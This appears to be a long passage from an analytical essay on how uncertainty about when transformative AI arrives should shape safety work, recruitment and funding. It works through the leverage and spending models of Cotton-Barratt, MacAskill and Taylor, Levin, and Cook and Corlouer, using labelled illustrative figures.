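added up over every scenario *s*, where *P(s)* is the scenario's probability and *L(s)* is the leverage of the work within it. A scenario with a 10% chance deserves as much attention as one with a 50% chance if effort achieves five times as much there. The lead-time formula is a special case, in which leverage is *V* if AI arrives after the work is finished and zero if it arrives before. Forecasters have argued about *P* for years, while *L* has had far less attention, as Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out.

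### Why early arrival may offer more leverage

If transformative AI arrives in two years, today's small field will have done much of the work that anyone ever does on its risks. If it arrives in thirty, today's field will have done very little of it. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this point about neglectedness into a formula. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, even to within a factor of ten, so the chance of solving the problem rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work *x*. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is

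[*P*(early) / *P*(late)] × [*n*(early) / *n*(late)] × [*x*(late) / *x*(early)]

where *n* measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which allows for nearsightedness. "Early" meant within 20 years and "late" meant the 50 years after that. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians of the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

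Only five people estimated the last ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's figures for another's could reverse the conclusion. The numbers are also out of date, since "early" then covered every year up to 2035 and most of today's argument is about dates within that window, but the formula is still useful. If the field grows at a continuous 20% a year, close to the historical rate for technical AI safety, the total work done by the time AI arrives in *T* years is proportional to e^(0.2*T*). An extra year of work then counts about four times as much (e^1.4) if AI arrives in three years as if it arrives in ten. If growth slows, the ratio is smaller.

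Neglectedness can justify aiming all of today's direct work at an unlikely scenario. In an invented example, early arrival has a 25% chance and late arrival 75%. People working today can supply one unit of labour, and people who join later will supply four, too late to help with early arrival. If returns to labour are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the best split of the five units matches the probabilities, with 1.25 for early arrival and 3.75 for late. Today's workers can't supply even 1.25 units, so they should put all their labour into the early scenario and leave the late one to those who join later.

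Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Ord's Forethought essay, agreed with many of its points but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. Plans are easier to target when less will change before advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, a planner can name the likely companies and techniques and the politicians who will be in office. Greenblatt also expects people to think more clearly about events that are near enough to picture. And he considers early arrival more dangerous, so most kinds of work can achieve more in that case.

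Greenblatt's forecast is early, though not extremely so. In the same comment, he gave a 25% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median for AI that beats all humans on the job was around 2033. His recommendation therefore depends in good part on leverage, since about half of his probability for automated R&D lies more than five years out.

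Wrongly expecting AI early may also do less harm than wrongly expecting it late. Greenblatt finds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well. Delaney adds that people who prepared for an early date will have time to change their plans if it passes, but people who prepared for a late date may have no time if AI comes sooner. This holds for a researcher who can switch topics in a month, but not for community building, which takes years and can't be made up at the end.

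In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord agreed that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he objects to advice that everyone should work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

### Why late arrival may offer more

Cotton-Barratt's other model changes one assumption, which reverses the answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so someone who raises the total done so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher for as long as the field grows. The relevant ratio is then between the amounts of work the scenarios have already received, and its median estimate was 3 instead of 10. Since 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival in this model. The model favours late arrival because it assumes that growth never levels off, and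 the first model favours early arrival because it assumes that today's work attracts no one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie in between and concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude. An excellent opportunity of one kind is therefore often better than an ordinary opportunity of the other.

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor make the most detailed case for later scenarios in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They estimate that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six if it continued from 2027 to 2035. According to the EA Forum copy, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, this range is based on how membership grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and committed funds by about 24% a year, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency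 exchange FTX. Those were good years, so the upper end looks optimistic for a forecast that covers decades.

Governments and other donors would also have more time to act in late scenarios, so they might take the best opportunities first or solve the problem without the movement's help. MacAskill and Taylor count this against prioritizing those scenarios. A larger movement in a much more crowded field may change less than a small one does now.

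If advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, there will also be eight to eighteen more years for knowledge to accumulate through science, philosophy and work on institutions. Researchers have analysed some dangers in depth only in the past few years, including AI-assisted coups. Delaney notes that many people who work on AI safety are junior and will have more influence in ten years, and that some work, such as certain international agreements, must happen in sequence.

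Politics could become more favourable too. Delaney suggests that advocates who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen have a reason to plan for later dates. The US government's improvised controls on AI models in 2026 somewhat weaken that reason, but a federal law still looks remote. Ord thinks mass unemployment could one day make slowing AI popular with voters, which would allow options that seem unrealistic today. But by then, national projects could control the most advanced AI, and people outside government would find them harder to influence than companies.

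Neglectedness can also favour late scenarios, if most people who care about AI risk are already working on early ones. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes how this happens even when everyone's forecast is right, because each funder backs only the few projects at the top of the same list. A project that would help in 30 years but not in 10 then gets no money. Ord similarly thinks that specialists in AI risk already hedge strongly against early arrival and may be betting on it, while governments do far too little about it. A civil servant could therefore reasonably shift towards early scenarios while a safety researcher with the same timeline shifts towards late ones.

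### When early scenarios look lost

Delaney's "firefighting" argument assumes that the overall risk is low. If AI will probably go well, most of the remaining danger comes from unusually early arrival, so people who want to prevent disaster should work on that scenario. But people who think disaster is almost certain if AI arrives soon may conclude the opposite. According to *Views on when AGI comes*, everyone will die if AGI arrives in five years, because nobody will have solved alignment by then. It advises people who cannot help within that time to work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years.

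This second argument is called "playing to your outs", a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come up. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommended this attitude to people who had lost hope about AI. The most obvious out is AI arriving late, because that leaves time to solve the problem.

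An S-shaped (logistic) curve connects the two arguments. Suppose the chance *p* of avoiding disaster follows this curve as effort increases. A small extra effort then raises *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. It falls to 0.09 when *p* is 10% or 90%, and to about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. The table applies the curve to the planner's timeline, with two invented opinions about the risk.

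| Arrival (all figures invented) | Probability | Takeover risk, moderate view | Leverage | Takeover risk, pessimistic view | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 years | 25% | 40% | 0.24 | 99% | 0.01 |
| In 3 to 10 years | 35% | 10% | 0.09 | 70% | 0.21 |
| In 10 to 20 years | 20% | 5% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Later | 20% | 2% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.25 |

On the moderate view, the total risk is about 15%, and two-thirds of it comes from AI arriving within three years. If the risk is spread evenly over those three years, half of the total comes from arrivals in the next 2.2 years, which is the 19th percentile of the planner's timeline. (Delaney guessed the 20th.) When probability is multiplied by leverage, the first three years account for 57% of what extra effort can achieve on the moderate view, compared with about 1% on the pessimistic view.

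The choice between firefighting and playing to one's outs therefore depends on how bad the early scenario is, and only an extreme estimate makes that scenario hopeless. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds, for companies that build AI as fast as they can, would put the early scenario at the point where extra work has the most leverage. The curve also assumes that a year of work pushes equally hard in every scenario, which is unlikely because some scenarios are more neglected than others. Even if the push is four times as strong in early scenarios, as in the example of a growing field, the pessimist's first three years account for only about 5%.

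Playing to one's outs also has a practical weakness. Commenters on the post objected that nobody can list all the ways AI might go well, whereas a card player can list every card left in the deck. Someone who treats late arrival as the only hope could neglect better chances in the next few years, or take reckless steps to force a delay. The post itself warns against building plans around one clever but unlikely scheme.

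### What a future without takeover is worth

Preventing an AI takeover does less good if the world then makes poor use of its future. MacAskill and Taylor therefore estimate how good the future would be in three scenarios, dated by when AI R&D is fully automated.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Very likely a US company that leads now | Probably a US project, though China could well lead | The US and China about equally likely |
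| The world at that point | Much like January 2026, with little AI in most industries and no binding international agreement | Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI | AI has long been part of the economy and society |
| Takeoff | Fast, driven mostly by better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still, perhaps with time to use human-level AI workers for safety |

Let *p* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *v* the value of the future if people do avoid it. On the scale MacAskill and Taylor use, 0 is an AI takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is *p* × *v*, and work can raise either factor:

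takeover impact = (increase in *p*) × *v*

trajectory impact = (increase in *v*) × *p*

Takeover impact is what alignment research mostly aims at. Trajectory impact comes from work such as preventing coups or helping society reason better. Each is a product of two terms, so someone who compares scenarios only by how much risk they could remove is leaving out half the calculation. Cutting the risk by two percentage points when *v* is 0.1 adds less than cutting it by one point when *v* is 0.3. (Those are invented figures.)

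MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *v* by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. The first is that people prevent a group of fewer than 20 from gaining control of nearly all the world's resources. The second is that they avoid other catastrophes, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic. The third is that enough of those in power have values that would lead somewhere good after careful reflection. The fourth is that this reflection, and the bargaining between people with different values, goes well.

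| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining succeed | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
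| Value of the future, *v* | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, but the order of the scenarios stays the same.)

Both put 2035 first, partly because the danger from the United States falls with later timelines while the danger from China rises. One country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of such a lead and a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one, which together add 19 percentage points to the chance of extreme concentration of power. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of the lead and a 50% risk if it gets one, which adds 5 points. For 2045, the American contribution falls to about 2 points and the Chinese contribution rises to 25.

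Avoiding takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one by Taylor's figures (0.27 ÷ 0.21), and 1.54 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points by Taylor's figures, or 1.54 by MacAskill's. Their estimates of the future's value differ by a factor of four or five, mostly because MacAskill thinks good values are much rarer among the powerful. This difference hardly affects the choice of scenario, because it cancels out when each author's estimate for one scenario is divided by their estimate for the other.

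The ratios depend on the weakest estimates. In the first two rows, where Taylor and MacAskill can point to wars, weapons and rival states, 2035 comes out ahead of 2027 by only about 4% in Taylor's estimates and 6% in MacAskill's. The rest of its advantage comes from values and reflection. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection. They first expected the value of the future to rise steadily with later dates, but changed their minds after thinking harder about China's growing influence. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. They still stand by the method of multiplying both terms.

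Their recommendations differ by type of work:

- People who already know the field well and can start direct work on takeover risk at once should probably focus on the early scenario. They may well be able to remove 30–50% more risk there, which is enough to make up for the lower value of the future.
- Funders who want to reduce takeover risk should look closer to 2035, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A slower takeoff might also let funders hire large numbers of AI researchers.
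- People who work on the trajectory should tentatively plan for 2045 or thereabouts, because the chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher by then.

Direct workers appear to meet the threshold of 1.54 easily. In a field growing by a continuous 20% a year, neglectedness alone would make an extra year of work count about five times as much with arrival in 2027 as with arrival in 2035. But MacAskill and Taylor published their estimates in January 2026, when the 2027 scenario was nearly two years away. It is now about one year away, so a direct worker who needs six months to find a job or learn a subject has lost much of the advantage.

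The recommendation for trajectory work is less secure. A higher chance of avoiding takeover can multiply the value of trajectory work by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of avoiding takeover in the early scenario. If early takeover risk is 10%, late scenarios gain at most 11% from this effect. If it is 50%, they can gain up to a factor of two. A loss of influence may offset this gain, because people who worry about AI risk now work in or alongside the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or one in China. Forethought's paper reaches no conclusion about whether it will be easier or harder to raise *v* later. Someone who thinks early takeover is unlikely therefore has little reason to plan trajectory work around 2045, unless they also expect better opportunities by then.

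Of the objections to his own view, Greenblatt is most sympathetic to one based on this kind of work. If much of the field's labour should go towards making the future better, and such work has more leverage later, fewer people should focus on AI arriving early. He doubts both premises but is very uncertain about them.

### Weighting the decisions that matter

In *Timelines to what* (Coefficient Giving, June 2026), Trevor Levin instead proposes that planners ask when people will make the decisions that shape AI's effects, because those decisions come both before and after any technical milestone. Some have probably been made already, and others would come after a milestone is safely reached, when people decide how to use what AI can do. Levin calls the resulting estimate the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

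Levin's example is a master's degree in public policy that lasts from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. If the planner's median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033 and the planner treats it as a deadline, starting work at once gives seven years at 1 unit a year, or 7 units. Taking the degree gives five years at 1.4 units, which is also 7. When Levin replaces the deadline with a distribution of arrival dates, the degree gives slightly more.

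Levin then replaces arrival dates with estimates of how the importance of decisions is spread over time. Greenblatt endorsed these figures in conversation: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. This places the important decisions noticeably later than Greenblatt's dates for automated R&D. Finally, Levin multiplies each share by a leverage weight of 3 before 2029, 1 for 2029–36 and 1/3 after that, which gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13. Dividing each product by their sum gives the adjusted shares.

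| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Adjusted share | Yearly output without the degree | Yearly output with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–32 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–36 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 1 | 1 |

With decision importance alone, the degree scores 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.40 = 1.03, compared with 1.00 for starting work at once. With the leverage weights, starting at once still scores 1.00 but the degree scores 0.74, because the student misses the two years that now carry 44% of the total.

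Only the weight on the years before 2029 affects this result, because the student is equally effective after 2036 with or without the degree. The degree is the worse choice if that weight exceeds 1.2, and Levin's is 3. With Levin's weights, the degree would have to make the student 100% more effective to break even, compared with 33% without the weights.

Levin took the weights from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 Coefficient Giving survey, and says they may be totally wrong. Neglectedness alone could plausibly produce a weight of about 3, since a field growing at a continuous 20% a year triples its total work in five and a half years. The result holds with a much smaller weight. Even with no leverage weights, the degree loses if the years before 2029 hold more than about 17.5% of decision importance and the other shares shrink in proportion. Greenblatt's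 figure of 15% predates METR's evidence that AI progress has accelerated, and anyone who now accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast would probably give a higher figure.

The example also assumes that a student does nothing useful for two years, although students can take internships and write for policymakers. But it counts each year's work only towards decisions made in that period, and someone who helps to draft a law in 2028 can affect decisions in 2031. The example therefore leaves out part of what a student gives up by going to university. Levin also notes that a degree is a fairly flexible investment. Research designed for a late arrival is a worse one, since researchers have to guess what AI and its developers will look like and compete with more people.

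### The same weights applied to recruitment

Levin's weights also change the comparison between recruitment and direct work. Without weights, recruitment was worth 2.7 on the planner's timeline and 1.6 on the earlier one, and direct work was worth 1 on both. The planner's bands roughly match Levin's periods, so arrival within three years gets a weight of 3, arrival in three to ten years a weight of 1, and both later bands a weight of 1/3. On the planner's timeline,

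direct work = 0.25 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 1/3 = 1.23

recruitment = 0.35 × 1 × 2 + 0.40 × 1/3 × 5 = 1.37

Recruitment still comes out ahead, but only by about a tenth. On the earlier timeline, which gives a 50% chance of arrival within three years, it falls behind by 0.93 to 1.87. The table separates the effects of the two weights. All its figures use the same invented probabilities and returns as before.

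| Weights on the three periods | Planner's timeline: recruitment | Planner's timeline: direct work | Earlier timeline: recruitment | Earlier timeline: direct work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1, 1, 1) | 2.70 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Early weight only (3, 1, 1) | 2.70 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Late weight only (1, 1, 1/3) | 1.37 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Both (3, 1, 1/3) | 1.37 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 1.87 |

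The late weight halves the value of recruitment on the planner's timeline, because 2.0 of the original 2.7 came from arrivals more than ten years away. This accounts for most of recruitment's lost lead. The early weight leaves recruitment unchanged but makes direct work more valuable, and on the earlier timeline it alone reverses the result. With the late weight at 1/3, recruitment breaks even when the early weight is about 3.5 on the planner's timeline and about 1.1 on the earlier one. Little evidence supports an early weight of exactly 3, so a planner with the first timeline could easily favor either option. On the earlier timeline, a planner would favor recruitment only if they believed that early arrival offers almost no extra leverage.

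Levin's weights leave out the value of the future, which MacAskill and Taylor argue is higher if AI arrives around 2035. Taylor's ratios would cut the early weight from 3 to about 2.3 and the late weight from 0.33 to about 0.17. Recruitment would then be worth 1.05 and direct work 1.00 on the planner's timeline, compared with 0.77 and 1.50 on the earlier timeline. MacAskill's ratios favor the same option on each timeline. For recruits who would do trajectory work, the late weight should perhaps be above 1, which would make recruitment clearly better on the planner's timeline even with the early weight at 3.

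The assumption that recruitment returns nothing within three years now matters much more, because the early weight would triple any return. On the earlier timeline, a year of recruitment would close the gap with direct work if it returned about 0.6 of a year of direct work within three years. The slower of the two hypothetical recruiters described earlier, who brings in half an extra worker after eighteen months, returns only 0.2. The faster one, who brings in two extra workers after a year, returns 1.3 and would beat direct work by 2.88 to 1.87.

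## How fast to spend money on reducing AI risk

Unused labour is lost, but a donor can invest money and spend a larger sum later. MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate* treats the choice of when to give as a general problem for donors. They can save for better opportunities or, if today's are good enough, borrow to give more now. Donors trying to reduce AI risk also face a date after which their money may do no good.

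Suppose a dollar does the same good whenever a funder spends it, as long as transformative AI has not arrived. Money that grows at a rate *r* is then worth keeping for *t* years if

(1 + *r*)^*t* × P(*T* > *t*) > 1

At 10% annual growth, a dollar becomes $1.33 after three years. The hypothetical planner sees a 75% chance that AI will not have arrived by then, so a saved dollar has an expected value of $1.33 × 0.75 = $1.00, and the planner is indifferent between saving and spending now. On the earlier timeline, with a 50% chance of arrival within three years, the saved dollar is worth only $0.67. Saving is better than spending now roughly when the growth rate exceeds the yearly chance of arrival, which is about 9% on the planner's timeline and 21% on the earlier one.

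Under this rule, a funder should spend either everything or nothing. In practice, the hundredth grant of a year does less good than the first, so funders do better by spreading their spending over time.

### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a simple model of this problem, which he later adapted to labour. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, people survive and get a benefit proportional to the logarithm of the remaining money.

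If the median arrival date for AGI is ten years away, the best schedule is to spend about 5% of the funder's money a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't appeared. With a median of 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year, starting a few decades before the median. With a median a hundred years away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.

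The rates are low partly because Dickens values money left over after AGI. In an earlier version that counted only survival, the funder spent a much larger share, sometimes the whole budget. He also assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale. This makes waiting look safer than it is, because a funder in the model who starts late can catch up at no extra cost.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

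Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, dropped that assumption and reached much higher rates. They tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

They imagine one funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk. *M* is the stock of money, *x* is yearly spending on research and *y* is yearly spending on influence:

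d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

Research, *R*, means the ability to make AGI go well if the funder's side controlled it completely. Influence, *I*, means control over how AI is actually developed, through laws or through personal connections. Each stock follows an equation of the same form:

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^η × *R*^α − λ*R*

d*I*/d*t* = *y*^η × *I*^α × *c*(*t*) − λ*I*

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish within a year, α sets whether a larger stock makes the next unit cheaper, and λ is the rate at which the stock loses value. The factor *c*(*t*) falls as more people compete to influence AI developers. Cook guessed separate values for research and influence.

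| | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to spending, η | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Growth from doubling a year's spending | 1.23 times | 1.15 times |
| Effect of the existing stock, α | 0 (none) | 0.3 (more influence makes further influence cheaper) |
| Loss of value, λ | 3% a year | 25% a year |

The two stocks combine into preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where γ is the weight on research and ρ is how easily one stock can replace the other. With ρ at 1, plenty of research can make up for having no influence. As ρ falls, the scarcer stock increasingly limits the total. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought the problem mainly technical but impossible to solve in practice without influencing developers.

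The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t* is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

where *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* is the steepness of the curve. (One published copy of the essay leaves out the "1 /" by mistake.) The funder chooses *x* and *y* over time to make this as large as possible:

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*dt*) d*t*

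Here *p*(*t*) is the AI timeline, and *d* is a discount for the chance that another disaster makes the work useless. With Cook's discount of 2% a year, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. No formula gives the best schedule, so a computer searches for it.

### A worked case

Cook and Corlouer also describe a reduced version with only money and research, without loss of value or a discount. Money grows at 10% a year from $4 billion, η is 0.3, and d*R*/d*t* is *x*^0.3, with *x* in millions of dollars.

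In this version, $400 million buys about 6.0 units of research in a year, and $1.2 billion buys only 8.4. Spending the whole $4 billion in one year buys 12 units, while spending $400 million a year for ten years buys 60. Even if the money first grew tenfold, spending it all in one year would buy only 24 units, so a funder who waits for certainty about the date loses most of the research the money could have bought.

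The table compares spending 5%, 10% or 30% of the remaining money each year. It uses Cook and Corlouer's inputs for a hard problem, which has a 4% chance of success if AGI arrives immediately and a steepness of 0.05. It also uses the planner's invented arrival dates and probabilities, with each band placed at a single date.

| Arrival (probabilities invented) | Planner's probability | Earlier timeline | Success if spending 5% a year | Success if spending 10% | Success if spending 30% |
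|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1.5 years | 25% | 50% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| After 6.5 years | 35% | 30% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| After 15 years | 20% | 10% | 72% | 79% | 73% |
| After 30 years | 20% | 10% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 93% |
| Overall, planner's timeline | | | 42.1% | **45.4%** | 44.9% |
| Overall, earlier timeline | | | 25.5% | 27.8% | **28.7%** |

The planner should spend 10% a year, but switch to 30% on moving to the earlier timeline. Spending 10% is better than 5% even if AGI takes fifteen years, because the extra early spending achieves more than the extra interest would. The effects are small, though. On the earlier timeline, switching to the better rate raises the chance of success by about 3% in relative terms, and choosing the wrong rate on the planner's original timeline lowers it by about 1%.

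The best spending rate also depends on how difficult the problem is. With Cook and Corlouer's inputs for medium difficulty (a 10% chance of success now and a steepness of 0.10), spending 30% is best on both timelines. Any of the three rules then almost guarantees success if AGI arrives late, so extra research matters only if AGI arrives early.

### Results by date and difficulty

The full model gives the same broad pattern. The table shows the average share of capital that the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better that schedule is than spending 2% a year on research and 2% on influence forever.

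| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success if AGI arrives now) | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium (10%) | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard (4%) | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.85%) | 5% (+1.55%) |

(For the hard problem with a 2050 median, Cook and Corlouer give 6.5% in one place and about 5% in another.)

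The invented planner's median of 2034 is about eight years away now, as a median of 2030 was when they published. The planner should therefore use the first column, and should probably spend even faster than it shows, because Cook fitted timelines with a curve that puts very little probability on the next few years, while the planner puts 25% on the next three.

When Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges for almost every input, the best fixed spending rate fell to 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage rule was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These lower rates come from few samples, but a funder unsure of the inputs as well as the date should give them some weight. They weaken the case for spending 25% or more a year.

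A funder who spends exactly their investment returns may be a better baseline than the 2% + 2% rule. The best spending schedule usually does 5–15% better than this baseline. When the essay appeared, one reader wondered whether such a small gain was worth pursuing, since funders were probably losing as much through other mistakes.

Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a sign shortly before AGI from which the funder learns exactly how much time is left. If the funder can spend 10% of the money in the six months after the alarm, the best schedule is worth 36% more than it would be without an alarm. If the funder can spend 20% over a year, it is worth 56% more. The best schedule also involves faster spending before the alarm than if there were none, so the prospect of a warning is not a reason to hold money back.

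These are the least reliable numbers in the model. One reviewer pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm depends on whether money is measured in millions or billions, because Cook used a different exponent for that period. For example, his research exponent falls from 0.3 to 0.05 after the alarm. As a result, spending $400 million in a year appears to buy about a fifth as much research after the alarm as before it if the unit is millions, but a quarter more if the unit is billions. The error does not affect the main table, which assumes no alarm.

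### Why influence pushes spending earlier

At Cook's loss rate of 25% a year, influence has a half-life of 2.8 years. Influence can be lost because an AI company that listens to a funder's grantees may fall behind a rival, or because new companies may enter the field. After ten years, 8% of today's influence would remain, compared with 74% of today's research.

This alone would be a reason to buy influence just before AGI arrives, but the funder doesn't know when that will be and can't store influence until then. Someone who gains the same amount of influence every year never holds more than about four years' worth, so being ready for AGI in the next few years means buying influence now and continuing to buy it.

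The price of influence also rises over time. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy 2% as much as in 2015, a thirtyfold increase on the 2022 price. A funder who saves for advanced AI arriving in 2045 will have to buy influence at close to that price. This makes late scenarios harder to win, so winning early ones becomes relatively more valuable.

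The effect is strongest when research cannot replace influence. Cook and Corlouer thought the field had far more research than influence, after adjusting for importance, so a funder must spend quickly on influence if the two are poor substitutes. If research and influence are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which lasts longer. AI governance is mostly influence in this sense, so the rate at which influence fades probably matters more there than the interest rate. That rate is also one of the weakest guesses, as Cook's 90% range for the yearly loss ran from 15% to 300%.

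### Betting against one's own timeline

A funder who expects AGI soon should usually spend soon to prepare for it. If the median forecast for AGI is 2030, the funder should save for later only when early success looks almost impossible, in effect betting that AGI will arrive late enough for the savings to help. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the chance of success is 0.1% if AGI arrives now, the discount rate is 0.5% and research can largely replace influence. A few decades of saving could then bring the funder to the point where extra resources raise the chance of success much faster.

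Even a funder who expects AGI around 2050 should spend heavily now if the problem is of medium difficulty, influence is hard to replace, and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this strategy deserved more study because the chance to use it will disappear.

Their second model replaces money with general capacity, which includes skills, people, trust and funds. The funder can let capacity grow or "crunch", which means using it up on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. At first, the best schedule crunches no more than about 3% of capacity a year if the median is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Crunching is heaviest after the most likely date for AGI to arrive, because capacity is still growing faster than the probability of arrival is falling. One reader asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. It is at least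 a reason not to use it for the next few years, when its curve again gives AGI almost no chance of arriving.

### What a better forecast is worth

Cook later extended the model to estimate how much a funder gains by improving its forecast. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. If a funder goes from being nearly certain of the medium timeline to being nearly certain of the short one, and changes its spending schedule to match, it gains 35–40%, judged by the new belief. The opposite change gains about 20%.

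The funder gains almost nothing from changes of less than 10 percentage points in its confidence, and very little from moving from 40% to 60%. Near the best choice, the loss from a mistake usually grows roughly with the square of its size. If being wrong by 100 points loses 40%, being wrong by 10 points loses about 0.4%.

A study with a one-in-ten chance of persuading such a funder to abandon a medium timeline for a short one would be worth about 4% on average, close to the 4.7% gain from 10% more money ($400 million) in Cook and Corlouer's main model. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two sets of assumptions, but it suggests that forecasting can be a very good investment if it might overturn a confident belief. Debating whether the chance of arrival before 2030 is 25% or 30% is worth far less to a funder.

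Cook also concluded in 2022 that actual spending was so far below even the medium-timeline schedule that a funder should spend more whichever timeline was right. The timeline affected only how much faster to spend.

### What the money models leave out

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reported thinking about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes only five. The computer search can also miss the best schedule. The main conclusion, that 3% a year was too slow, holds across many inputs, but the difference between 12% and 18% means little.

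Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it left out research the funder doesn't pay for. If universities, companies and governments solve much of the problem anyway, the timing of a funder's spending matters less, especially if AGI comes late. The model also treats the arrival date as fixed, so it gives no value to spending that helps slow AI down. Cook and Corlouer expected little chance of delaying an early arrival, but the pacing proposals of 2026 make that harder to believe.

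Assuming a single funder is another simplification. The same reviewer argued that someone who controls only part of the money should treat the problem as a game, because when one donor gives more, others may give less. Cook agreed this was a fair point but thought one large actor was a good enough approximation for people who share the goal of avoiding an AI catastrophe.

Another objection is that there may be too few good projects. One reader thought funders would do harm if they lowered their standards enough to spend at the recommended rate, perhaps by giving the field a reputation for waste. Funders may also run out of projects worth backing. Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out both possibilities, because its returns to spending shrink but never reach zero or turn negative.

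### Spending in 2026

Spending has risen much faster than funders planned in 2022. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. It gives shorter timelines as one reason for the increase, but thinks most of this work is worth doing even if timelines are long. It also wants organisations to be ready for new donors, and argues that money is worth more to them now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

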